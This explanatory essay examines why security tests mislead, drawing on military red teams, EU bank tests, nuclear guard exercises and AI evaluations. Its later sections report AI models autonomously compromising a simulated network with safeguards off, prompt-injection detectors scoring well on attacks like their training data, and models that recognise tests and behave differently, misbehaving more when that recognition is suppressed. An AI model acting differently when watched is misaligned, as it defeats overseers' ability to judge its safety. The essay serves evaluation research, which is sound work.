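The US combatant commands are headquarters that direct forces in a region such as the Pacific or for a function such as transport. In their exercises, the more important limit was that red teams could usually get into the networks but could seldom do any damage there, as DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* reported for fiscal 2013. DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity* described somewhat more realistic exercises, in which red teams mostly gained access and copied information, but the officers in charge usually did not let the opposing force use that information to influence operations. DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* adds that these officers often refused to let the opposing force launch physical attacks based on stolen data.

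The officers understandably feared that a cyber attack would distract from a major exercise's many training objectives or make them unattainable. Many exercises were also short. DOT&E observed in 2017 that five days were barely enough to confirm that units were ready for their basic missions, even without a cyber attack. As in Millennium Challenge 2002, one event had to serve as both training and test, and training took priority.

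Under this restriction, a red team that enters a network and copies the plans can show that attackers could reach them, but not whether the headquarters could keep working if attackers altered the plans or shut the network down. The staff might switch to other means of communication within minutes, or they might lose control of their forces. Participants who have only trained with working networks may assume they could switch quickly. DOT&E warned of a "false sense of security" in its 2014 review and of a "false sense of confidence" in 2017 and again in 2021, when it said that this affected leaders as well as troops.

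In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed the armed forces to include realistic cyber conditions in major exercises. In fiscal 2022 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that most exercises now had some kind of cyber adversary, but organisers still seldom permitted realistic effects. After a decade of assessments, DOT&E had only limited data on whether units could continue their missions against an advanced attacker.

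Some limits helped the red teams. Most assessments in fiscal 2013 involved only local network staff, although regional and central organisations were doing more and more of the real defending. A red team that beat the local staff had therefore not shown it could beat the whole defence, and DOT&E acknowledged that this made the impact of the attacks hard to assess. Regional defenders took part in half the assessed exercises the following year, but DOT&E still called the defence against dedicated attacks generally poor, so the missing defenders probably don't explain most of the earlier break-ins.

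### Red teams that stay all year

To overcome the shortage of time, DOT&E proposed a Persistent Cyber Opposing Force, a group of red teams that would attack a command's networks throughout the year. Leaders at Pacific Command and two other commands approved its rules in fiscal 2014, and Pacific Command approved year-round activity in fiscal 2015.

Red teams had negotiated separate rules of engagement for each event, network and team, which delayed tests and exercises. Standing rules removed much of this work. A team could explore a network slowly, keep the access it gained, and use it when an exercise began, much as a foreign intelligence service might prepare for a war. It reported vulnerabilities to the people responsible for the network, helped them find a fix, and later checked that it had worked.

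DOT&E described an early success in which the force, outside any formal test or exercise, found an important vulnerability in networks that supported Pacific Command. The network managers fixed it with the force's help, and the force confirmed the repair. Short scheduled exercises might have missed the vulnerability.

Longer operations are also useful because a network can have strong outer defences and weak inner ones. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that the outer defences of most assessed commands and services were effective, but that defences against intruders who had got past them were often lacking. It judged that a persistent attacker would very probably get through any outer defence eventually. If a red team spends a week failing to get in, the defenders win the exercise, but their inner defences remain untested.

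The main obstacle to persistent operations was a shortage of planners and operators. Six commands had such operations in fiscal 2021, but the shortage was so severe that DOT&E called the work more "part-time" than persistent. Experienced red-team members were leaving for private companies, which paid better and let them work from home. Two years later, three red teams ran a joint operation of about six months against Pacific and transport headquarters, with targets based on real intelligence. DOT&E hoped eventually to offer every combatant command such an operation each year.

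Giving a red team more time on a network removes only some of the limits on its test. When DOT&E compared its red teams with advanced foreign attackers in 2021, the most frequent shortcomings included too little time on the network, limited tools, deficient techniques and unrealistic rules of engagement. Even after six months inside a network, a team cannot show how an attack would affect a mission if the exercise's organisers forbid it to disrupt anything.

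### The position in March 2026

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) shows that testing had grown, with the office supporting more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, up from 45 in fiscal 2021. These included six persistent campaigns, in which red teams used access gained at commands around the world to attack targets in other regions. Commands were still wary of anything that might endanger their training objectives, and allowed "controlled, low-impact effects". DOT&E was still working to widen the range of effects that red teams may cause.

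The testers also tried more kinds of attack. In nine of the events, teams tested the physical security of military facilities, and at several sites they found weaknesses that would let an intruder get into the computer networks. A test conducted only over the network would not have found these weaknesses.

The report also says that red teams were finding it harder to gain access and keep it. Better defences are one possible explanation, and DOT&E had independent evidence for it in 2017, when it found that defenders were installing software updates more reliably and detecting more intrusions than three years earlier. But weaker attackers would produce the same result, and the red teams had lost many of their most experienced members. DOT&E reported the teams' difficulties and asked for more resources for them in the same sentence. A positive control would help separate the two explanations.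 If the same teams could still break into a network with known flaws as easily as before, their difficulties elsewhere would more likely be due to better defences.

### What a clean result would have meant

The tests that GAO reviewed establish that the systems had serious flaws when the testers attacked them, though developers may have fixed some of them before the weapons entered service. The limits on the testers do not weaken this finding, because a foreign intelligence service can also look up a default password and would have far longer than 41 hours to do it.

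If the same teams had found nothing, these limits would have prevented anyone from concluding that the weapons were secure. Testers who find nothing in 41 hours may be testing a secure system, but they may also be testing one they could have broken into in the third week, or immediately through the contractor's network.

In fiscal 2022, red teams could not break into or move around the headquarters networks of at least two commands, even when the commands gave them some initial access. This is good evidence of progress, and DOT&E concluded that defences had improved against attackers of low and moderate ability. It did not conclude the same about advanced attackers, because its red teams could not imitate them well enough.

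In one of the weapon tests, the system satisfactorily kept out remote attackers, who had neither an account nor physical access, but not insiders or unauthorised people who could get physically close to it, such as a visitor on a tour of a ship. If the testers had attacked only from a distance, they would have reported a satisfactory result to the Pentagon and missed that a visitor could compromise the weapon.

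## Can extra help for the testers make up for the limits?

A red team with two weeks cannot spend a year learning how a system works, but the people who run the system can explain it and provide design documents, an ordinary user's account or a foothold (a computer inside the network from which the team can continue its attack). This help is a form of compensation, an advantage the sponsor gives the testers to make up for a limit it cannot remove. If the help matches what a patient attacker would have gained earlier in a year-long attack, a two-week test can stand in for the later part of that attack.

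An attacker usually has to get into a network, move to the machines that matter, and then steal or damage something. A team that starts with access to the network skips the first step. Its success shows what an intruder could do once inside, but not how hard it is to get in.

How much this matters depends on the attacker in the threat model. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting into a network in any fortnight, and each fortnight is an independent attempt. Someone who keeps trying for a year gets in unless all 26 attempts fail, so the probability is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94 per cent. Starting the test from a foothold treats entry as certain, which slightly overstates this attacker's chance but overstates tenfold the chance of someone who gives up after one fortnight. But the attempts may not be independent. If the outer defences have no flaw that the attacker can find, every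 attempt will fail, and a test from a foothold then shows the later stages of an attack that would never have got that far.

### The dispute over inside information

Officials from two of the US weapons programmes that GAO audited in 2018 objected to the extra help testers received or requested. Officials from one programme said that the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from the other complained that testers had asked for details of the system's design, and said that a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to identify problem areas. The test organisations and the US National Security Agency dismissed these objections, saying that adversaries do not face the testers' deadlines and small budgets, and that testers are given extra information and access to better simulate moderate to advanced attackers. GAO reported the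 exchange under a heading about programme offices' possible false sense of confidence, which suggests that it sided with the testers.

The testers are right about foreign intelligence services. GAO notes that advanced attackers probe systems and steal data to learn about a target in detail before they design an attack. Design documents therefore give testers the kind of knowledge that such attackers acquire on their own. Many of the most embarrassing findings also needed no inside help, since anyone could have looked up the default passwords. An official who rejects a finding because the testers had the design documents should have to show that the attack depended on them.

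The officials are right when someone uses the result to make a claim about weaker attackers or about how quickly an attack could succeed. An outsider might need months to take control of a system that a team took over within a day after studying the documents. The testers' reply also leaves part of the officials' complaint about problem areas unanswered. A spy can steal a blueprint but may have no way to ask the engineers what worries them. The engineers can only point to weaknesses they already suspect, and a team that spends its two weeks on those may miss the ones nobody suspects. A clean result would then cover less of the system than it appears to.

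Much of the disagreement disappears if the testers state which help each attack used. For example, a team might be given an ordinary account and the design documents. It uses the account and a missing software update to become an administrator. Any attacker who can trick one employee into revealing a password could do the same. The team also finds an undocumented maintenance command in the design documents and uses it to shut the system down. Only attackers who could steal the documents or discover the command themselves could repeat this second attack. Both findings may be worth fixing, but a programme meant mainly to stop amateurs would install the missing update first.

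Help also has limits that the testers didn't address in their reply. They said it let them simulate moderate to advanced attackers, but in the test reports GAO reviewed, they tended to portray attackers of low to moderate ability. Documents and accounts save testers time but don't give them the skills and specialised tools of a leading intelligence service. Even if a team with plenty of inside information had failed to break into a weapon, that would not have shown that the weapon could withstand such a service.

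### Leg-ups in European bank tests

European financial authorities have a formal procedure for making up for the limits on testers. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a set of rules under which red teams attack banks and other financial firms with the firms' consent. Such tests are now compulsory for some firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on how the financial sector copes with computer failures and attacks. Significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which the European Commission modelled on TIBER-EU, sets out the detailed requirements.

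The red team attacks the live systems that support the firm's critical functions, and only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test. Before the attack, a separate company spends about four weeks studying who might want to attack the firm and how. The control team then uses this research to select at least three scenarios. Each has "flags", the targets that the red team must try to reach. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) allows one of the scenarios to use methods that no known attacker has yet tried.

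The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, not counting planning or writing the report. The Commission set this minimum to give testers time for every phase of a realistic attack. The weapons tests typically lasted only a few days or weeks. Still, the ECB accepts that real attackers may spend months on preparation alone and ignore the laws that bind the testers. The ECB adds that knowledge of a firm's internal network is often the hardest thing to obtain lawfully.

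The remedy is a "leg-up", which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) defines as assistance or information that the control team gives the testers when they cannot advance along an attack path on their own and have no reasonable alternative. Lack of time or resources is an accepted reason for giving one. The Commission distinguishes leg-ups that provide information from those that provide access, for example to an internal network.

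Most leg-ups are planned in advance. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), the red team lists the help it may need in each scenario, who would grant it and by what deadline. If the red team is still stuck at the deadline, the control team can provide the help if the financial authority's test manager agrees. The red team may also ask for help that is not in the plan, with the same approvals.

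Suppose the plan gives the team four weeks to get into a bank. The team fails, receives an employee's laptop at the start of the fifth week, and reaches the payment system three weeks later. The bank has learned that its outer defences held against this team for four weeks, and that someone with an employee's laptop could reach the payment system in three weeks. Without the leg-up, the team might have spent all 12 weeks of the test outside and left the inner defences untested, as can happen in the US military exercises.

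The ECB restricts what a leg-up may contain. Information the firm provides should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without legal or ethical limits. The control team should not give the red team direct access to the flags or disable security controls. Handing over a flag would decide the outcome in advance, much as the control group did in Millennium Challenge 2002, and disabling a control would remove part of what the test is meant to examine.

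The red team must list every leg-up and any departure from the plan in its report, and the summary for the authority must list the leg-ups again. Readers also need to know why the team was stuck. The ECB's guidance on test plans mentions lack of time, lack of knowledge about the business, and successful protection by the firm. If the team was close to getting in when time ran out, the leg-up probably replaced a few more weeks of work. If the team had run out of ideas, the rest of the test was a hypothetical exercise about what would happen if a better attacker got in. The later findings are useful in both cases, but a bank has more reason to worry about them in the first.

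The rules also allow for cases where the firm's defenders catch the red team. As a last resort, the two sides may continue the test together. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the testers resume the attack after being detected. Anything they achieve afterwards shows what a more careful intruder might do, while the detection counts in the defenders' favour.

The firm decides how much background information to provide and in what detail, which is a weakness of the system. The ECB says that firms which give more relevant information gain more from the test, but a firm that mainly wants a flattering report has a reason to give little. The ECB reduces this temptation by not grading the test as a pass or fail. When the test is over, the authority attests that the firm conducted it according to the core requirements, not that the firm is secure. The red team and the defenders also review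 the attack together and discuss what else the team could have achieved with more time and resources. Their answers are informed guesses, but they can check some of them, because the Commission's rules let them try alternative attacks on the live systems at this stage or return to planned ones that the team had been unable to complete. By then the defenders know about the test, so these later attacks can show that a weakness exists but not whether the defenders would have noticed an intruder using it.

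### An AI test that favoured the attacker

Evaluators of AI models sometimes favour the attacker to learn what a model could do with few obstacles. They can use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practice attacks. The AI model plays the attacker, and the evaluators measure the model's ability, whereas a bank test measures the bank's defences.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

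Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives details from AISI's technical report. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that guards individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with access to the network but no login details, and had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the research section's administrator password. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

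In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders had planted a sequence of weaknesses for the model to find. Zero Energy contained no planted route, so AISI had removed one advantage. But the models still had several others:

- AISI tested them without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- Nobody monitored the network or responded to alarms.
- The builders had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
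- The machines lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

AISI had not intended the last of these, though in practice it helped the models. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models had unintentionally begun from "a position of assumed compromise".

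AISI also limited the models by giving them no internet access and using a small network that offered fewer ways in than most real ones. AISI thought larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the results.

### What the result supports

The runs show that both Astra models can navigate a carefully built network on their own and take control of its most sensitive part, if they start with some internal access and nobody interferes. All 23 completed runs succeeded, so luck is not a plausible explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which suggests that the advantages alone did not make the range easy, although AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. According to AISI, the Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

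Progress had been fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier range that simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The Last Ones and Zero Energy differ in too many ways for anyone to calculate the improvement from these figures, and AISI could not say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is.

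AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate the models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk category. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify if it devises and carries out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The runs are good evidence that the models can devise new strategies against a hardened target, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack from end to end, because the router error let them skip the break-in from outside. However, OpenAI had other grounds for the rating, which it had already given GPT-6.2 Astra in its safety documentation on 17 November.

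Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the models' underlying abilities, since the limits on budget and internet access can only have held them back. But in attacks on real companies the models would lose the advantages they had in the range, so their perfect record is neither a minimum nor a maximum for their success rate against a defended network.

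### What the result leaves open about defended networks

The most important open question is whether a security team would stop the models. A median run of 15 hours gives defenders time to notice something and disconnect the affected machines. Experiments on a live network may also produce failed logins and other signs of an intruder, which carry no penalty in the range. AISI had acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked both active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

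Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The two statements are consistent because the absence of defenders made the test much easier than attacking a bank with staff on watch all night, but only a little easier than attacking a firm where nobody reads the alarms. Even the operators of US weapons often failed to notice the test teams in their systems.

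Switching off the safeguards has a similar effect. The result applies most directly to someone who has already found a way around them, and does not show how difficult that is. OpenAI has tested this separately, and reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the remaining 8.5 per cent by the success rate in the range would not give the risk of a real attack, because the first figure is for individual requests and the second is for whole attacks. A real attacker can also rephrase a refused request, while OpenAI can monitor accounts and restrict those that look suspicious. AISI tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards.

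The result with safeguards off may become more directly relevant over time. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to have comparable abilities during 2027. Users can often remove these models' safeguards, and no company monitors what they do with the models on their own machines.

A failure by Astra would have been reassuring, because a model that cannot take over an unwatched network with its safeguards off is unlikely to take over a watched one with its safeguards on. Once a model succeeds, evaluators need to put the obstacles back to find out which would stop it. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to start by varying access, testing models separately from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. Adding a security team that can respond would address the larger uncertainty.

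### When compensation works

Extra help can make up for a test's limits only if it replaces something that the attacker in the threat model would gain, and only if the testers record it. AISI's router error shows why the record matters. If AISI had not found and disclosed the error, readers would have concluded that the models had broken in through the outward-facing machines, when they had not needed to.

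When the rules forbid a method, even well-chosen and fully recorded help can supply what the method would have produced, but it cannot replace the method. For example, a red team is not allowed to bribe a bank employee, but the bank can give it an employee's password. The test then shows how much damage an attacker could do with that password. It does not show whether employees would accept a bribe, or whether a colleague would notice and report it. For some forbidden methods, the sponsor has nothing to hand over, because the only way to see the method's effect is to carry it out.

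| Limit on the testers | Help that can stand in | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to study the system | Design documents | Whether an attacker could obtain the same knowledge |
| Too little time to break in | An account or a foothold | Whether the outer defences would hold for longer |
| No bribery or threats | An employee's password or laptop | Whether staff would give in or report the approach |
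| No attacks on a contractor's network | The access that the contractor has | The contractor's own defences |
| No attacks by radio | None | Whether the receivers let an attacker in |
| No disruption of operations | None | Whether the organisation could keep working |

If extra help cannot make up for a banned method, the sponsor has to relax the ban or accept that the test does not cover that method. The ECB's rules relax one such ban when a financial firm and its technology supplier are tested together. At least one scenario must then cover the supplier's own systems. The US team was not allowed to attack a contractor's systems, even though the weapon it tested relied on a contractor's network.

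## What if the defender knows the test is coming?

A test can also mislead if the defenders are better prepared than on an ordinary day. They may know which attacks are coming and rehearse for those, or they may know only the date and strengthen everything until the test is over. The European bank tests avoid both problems by not telling the defenders about the test. Guards at US nuclear sites have had both kinds of foreknowledge, and AI safeguards and models can have something similar.

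### Guards who had seen the attacks

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). In 2003 its guards came from a contractor, Wackenhut Services. A live mock attack cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so planners used a computer to simulate attacks and staged only some of them to check the simulations.

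On 26 June 2003 the site staged four mock attacks to collect realistic data for its security plan. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them, but the guards won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked DOE's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, for help. According to the inspector general's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before.

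Both guards denied that this had affected what they did or told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which of the four attacks was under way. They concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable. The guards might have won without the leak, since the simulations may have been too pessimistic, and a live test is supposed to reveal such errors. But after the leak, nobody could tell whether the simulations had been wrong or the guards had won because they knew what to expect.

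The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described leaks going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had allegedly told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether there would be a diversion. Managers had also replaced less prepared guards with the best prepared ones. Trucks had been parked to give the defenders cover, and six or seven extra armed guards might be on stand-by. To disable the laser sensors that register simulated fatal shots, some guards had removed the batteries or smeared the sensors with Vaseline.

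The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to confirm or refute it. Two Wackenhut employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They said training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. Even if they were right, the tests mostly covered the attacks the guards had practised most. Wackenhut also helped plan the tests in which its guards defended the site.

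A similar leak happened in 2012. After a real break-in at Y-12 on 28 July, DOE sent inspectors to examine the guard force. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) established that supervisors had circulated the questions with the answers. DOE had asked the site's main contractor to review the test because its own officials at such sites often knew too little about guard operations to do so. The guard company's staff said they had not intended to cheat, which the inspector general found hard to believe.

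### Power plants with a year's notice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial nuclear power plants, told the plants' defenders when to expect its mock attacks. It has staged these attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. It bases them on the "design basis threat", its definition of the attackers a plant must be able to repel, including their number, training, weapons and tactics.

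Until 2001 the NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice, so that they could assemble a second team of guards to protect the plant during the exercise. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reports that many plants used the time to add guards, fences and defensive positions, which they could remove afterwards. GAO examined the reports on 80 exercises, each of which included several mock attacks. In 45 of them, the plant had strengthened its defences or given its guards extra training. Ten of these 45 plants (22 per cent) failed to stop one or more of the mock attacks, compared with 19 of the 35 (54 per cent) that used only the security in their approved plans.

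The plants decided for themselves whether to prepare, so those that did may have been better run anyway. The exercise reports mentioned extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 exercises had used more guards than planned, on average 80 per cent more. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 exercises used the planned number, so at least seven of the 35 supposedly unprepared plants also had extra guards. The failure rate on an ordinary day may therefore have been higher than 54 per cent. The ten failures at strengthened plants are the most informative results, because a plant that fails with extra guards would probably fail without them.

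The attackers were also weak. They were off-duty guards and managers, usually carrying rubber guns, and they never used all the capabilities in the design basis threat. The official in charge told GAO that using them all would have led to too many defeats and might have ended the programme.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that GAO had mischaracterised its inspections and overlooked substantial improvements in security. But GAO had not assessed security at individual plants, so the plants could have been secure even if the exercises were poor evidence of it.

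In November 2000 the NRC stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for an exercise, but it held only eight more exercises before suspending the programme in September 2001. It started a new one in 2004. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that notice had fallen to 8–12 weeks, that each site would face an exercise every three years instead of eight, and that laser equipment had replaced the rubber guns. The attackers now had training in military tactics. GAO staff who observed three of the new inspections still saw ways for guards to anticipate the attacks. The attackers usually moved soon after the agreed start time. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety check may have revealed the targets, and at another the guards could see the attackers getting into position.

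One site's performance left enough doubt that the NRC ordered a second inspection. The operator spent $37 million over the next six months, and the site then defended itself adequately. The operator knew the second inspection was coming, but much of its preparation did not limit what the test could show about an ordinary day. It had raised the site's bullet-resistant guard posts and demolished buildings that could hide attackers, and those changes would remain after the inspection.

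Even with shorter notice, a plant knows what kind of threat it will be tested against, because the NRC uses the same design basis threat that the plant designed its defences around. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself essentially depends on how closely a real attack resembles that threat. The NRC's commissioners had left out two weapons that their own staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a plant.

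### Why more tests do not remove the error

As before, R is the set of attacks available to real attackers and F is the set that would succeed. Suppose testers could try every attack in R, with no limits on time or methods, and all of them failed. This would show that no attack in R was also in F on the day of the test. On an ordinary day, with fewer guards on duty, F may be larger. To conclude that the plant is safe, the sponsor also has to assume that any attack that would succeed on an ordinary day would have succeeded during the test. The testers cannot establish this, even with no limits on what they try.

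Let p(test) be the share of attacks that succeed under test conditions and p(use) the share that would succeed in ordinary conditions. The success rate measured in n tests differs from p(use) because of chance and because p(test) differs from p(use). The typical error from chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the difference between p(test) and p(use) stays the same however large n is.

GAO's figures illustrate this if we assume that preparation explains the whole difference between 22 and 54 per cent. The typical chance error in the 22 per cent figure is about 6 percentage points with 45 exercises, and would be about 3 with 180. More exercises would therefore make the 22 per cent estimate more precise, but the failure rate on ordinary days would still be 54 per cent.

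When the defenders know which attacks are coming but not when, the error comes from the choice of attacks. The testers try only attacks that the defenders have prepared for, and repeating those attacks doesn't show how the system would handle any others.

### Safeguards trained on the test attacks

AI developers can make this mistake without anyone cheating. Many safeguards are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. If evaluators take their test attacks from the collection that supplied the training examples, they test the safeguard on attacks like those it was trained on.

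Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, examined 15 classifiers that detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. Liu set each classifier to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless inputs, then measured how many attacks it caught. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA, a public benchmark of emails, tables and computer code, but only 2.1 per cent of those in AgentDojo, where the attacks are text planted in the output of an agent's tools. PIGuard's published training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA.

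The attacks behind the 95.1 per cent were not in PIGuard's training data. BIPIA divides its attack texts into a training half and a test half, and Liu counted only the test half. When Liu included both halves, the score rose only to 97.9 per cent. PIGuard seems to have benefited mainly from training on the same kinds of emails and tables with similar attacks inside them.

Another comparison supports this explanation. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu hid all 62 in the product names of a simulated online shop. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the cases that used an instruction from its training data and 55.8 per cent of those that used one of the other nine, so training on the wording did not improve detection in a new setting.

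PIGuard would presumably catch BIPIA-style attacks just as well in real use. Its high score is misleading only as evidence of how well it would catch other attacks, including those planted in the tool outputs it would have to screen in an agent.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a similar drop in a test of ten safety filters. The filter with the highest overall score classified 91.0 per cent of 1,300 public prompts correctly, but only 33.8 per cent of 145 new ones. Young suspects that training data overlapped with the public prompts but says this is unproven. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many disguised harmful requests as business or research. Almost all the new prompts were harmful, whereas the public set included hundreds of harmless conversations, which most filters usually allowed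 correctly. Liu's results are better evidence of overlap because Liu searched the training data directly.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect a test and behave differently, much as a power plant might post extra guards for an exercise. New attacks do not solve this problem if the model can still detect the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether someone had constructed it to probe a model's behaviour. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In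 each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then may be better still.

These scores show whether models can recognise a test when asked. In an actual test, a model might not consider whether it is being tested, or might recognise the test and behave as usual. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines how Qwen3-32B behaves on the FORTRESS dataset, where the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing it. When it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Differences between the requests may explain part of this gap. Still, the result suggests that recognising a test can make a model look either more or less safe than it is, so evaluators cannot correct for it by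 subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score.

Experiments that directly alter a model's recognition of tests provide stronger evidence. Anthropic suppressed activity patterns in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with noticing fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then misbehaved more and was less likely to say it was being tested. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that similar changes to several openly available models significantly affected their safety behaviour, but the effects differed between models.

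*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say in their reasoning that they are being tested. The findings may be compatible, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the problem already affects safety decisions. According to the same paper, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test.

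### Hiding the test or changing the attacks

An unannounced test keeps defenders from preparing for the date, but it is hard to arrange where guards carry real weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* (2003) lists safety and the need to coordinate two sets of guards as reasons for advance notice. Organisers can still hide the hour and the target, and they can stop defenders from adding people. After officials learned that stand-by guards had taken part in tests at Oak Ridge, Wackenhut began recording where guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions.

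Another solution, used by DOE, is to let sites strengthen their defences before an exercise but require them to keep the improvements. Inspectors return later to check. This makes ordinary conditions more like the test, but it works better for fences than for alertness, because guards cannot stay as alert all year as they are during an exercise.

If the defenders know the attacks, the testers need different ones, and for AI safeguards these should come from a different source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained attack detectors on 18 datasets. A typical detector scored 0.996 when tested on examples held back from each dataset, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Fomin held back whole datasets, the score fell to 0.912. A separate classifier could identify which dataset an example came from 96.6 per cent of the time, so a detector could do well in the first test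 partly by recognising the source.

Even attacks from a new source stop being new once developers train on them. Evaluators often cannot check whether this has happened. Of the 15 detectors Liu tested, only two had enough public information about their training data for an audit. Liu also used fixed sets of attacks, and warns that attackers who adapted to a particular detector would get past it more often.

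If a model can recognise tests, evaluators can try to make the test look like real use. One way is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the tested model write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, but the models' judgements still depended on which company's model was in the original conversation. Removing obvious signs such as multiple-choice questions may also help less as models grow, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on context.

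Evaluators with access to a model's internals can instead try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) checked this method with what was in effect a positive control. They trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method may work less well on models that have learned to recognise tests without such training, and outside evaluators rarely have the access it needs.

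Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in use is the most direct remedy, because it measures the difference between p(test) and p(use). Evaluators could count how often a model helps with one kind of harmful request in a test and in records of real conversations. The requests have to be similar, though, and many of the most dangerous ones may be too rare in the records for a useful count. Evaluators also can't make this comparison until people are using the model.

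Inspectors can visit a nuclear site unannounced to count the guards on an ordinary shift, but real attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how often the guards would stop one. The 2012 break-in at Y-12 was one of the few times anyone could directly observe how such a site performs under ordinary conditions. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that guards had responded ineptly to alarms and that critical security equipment was in disrepair.

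## How much does the result depend on what the attacker may do?

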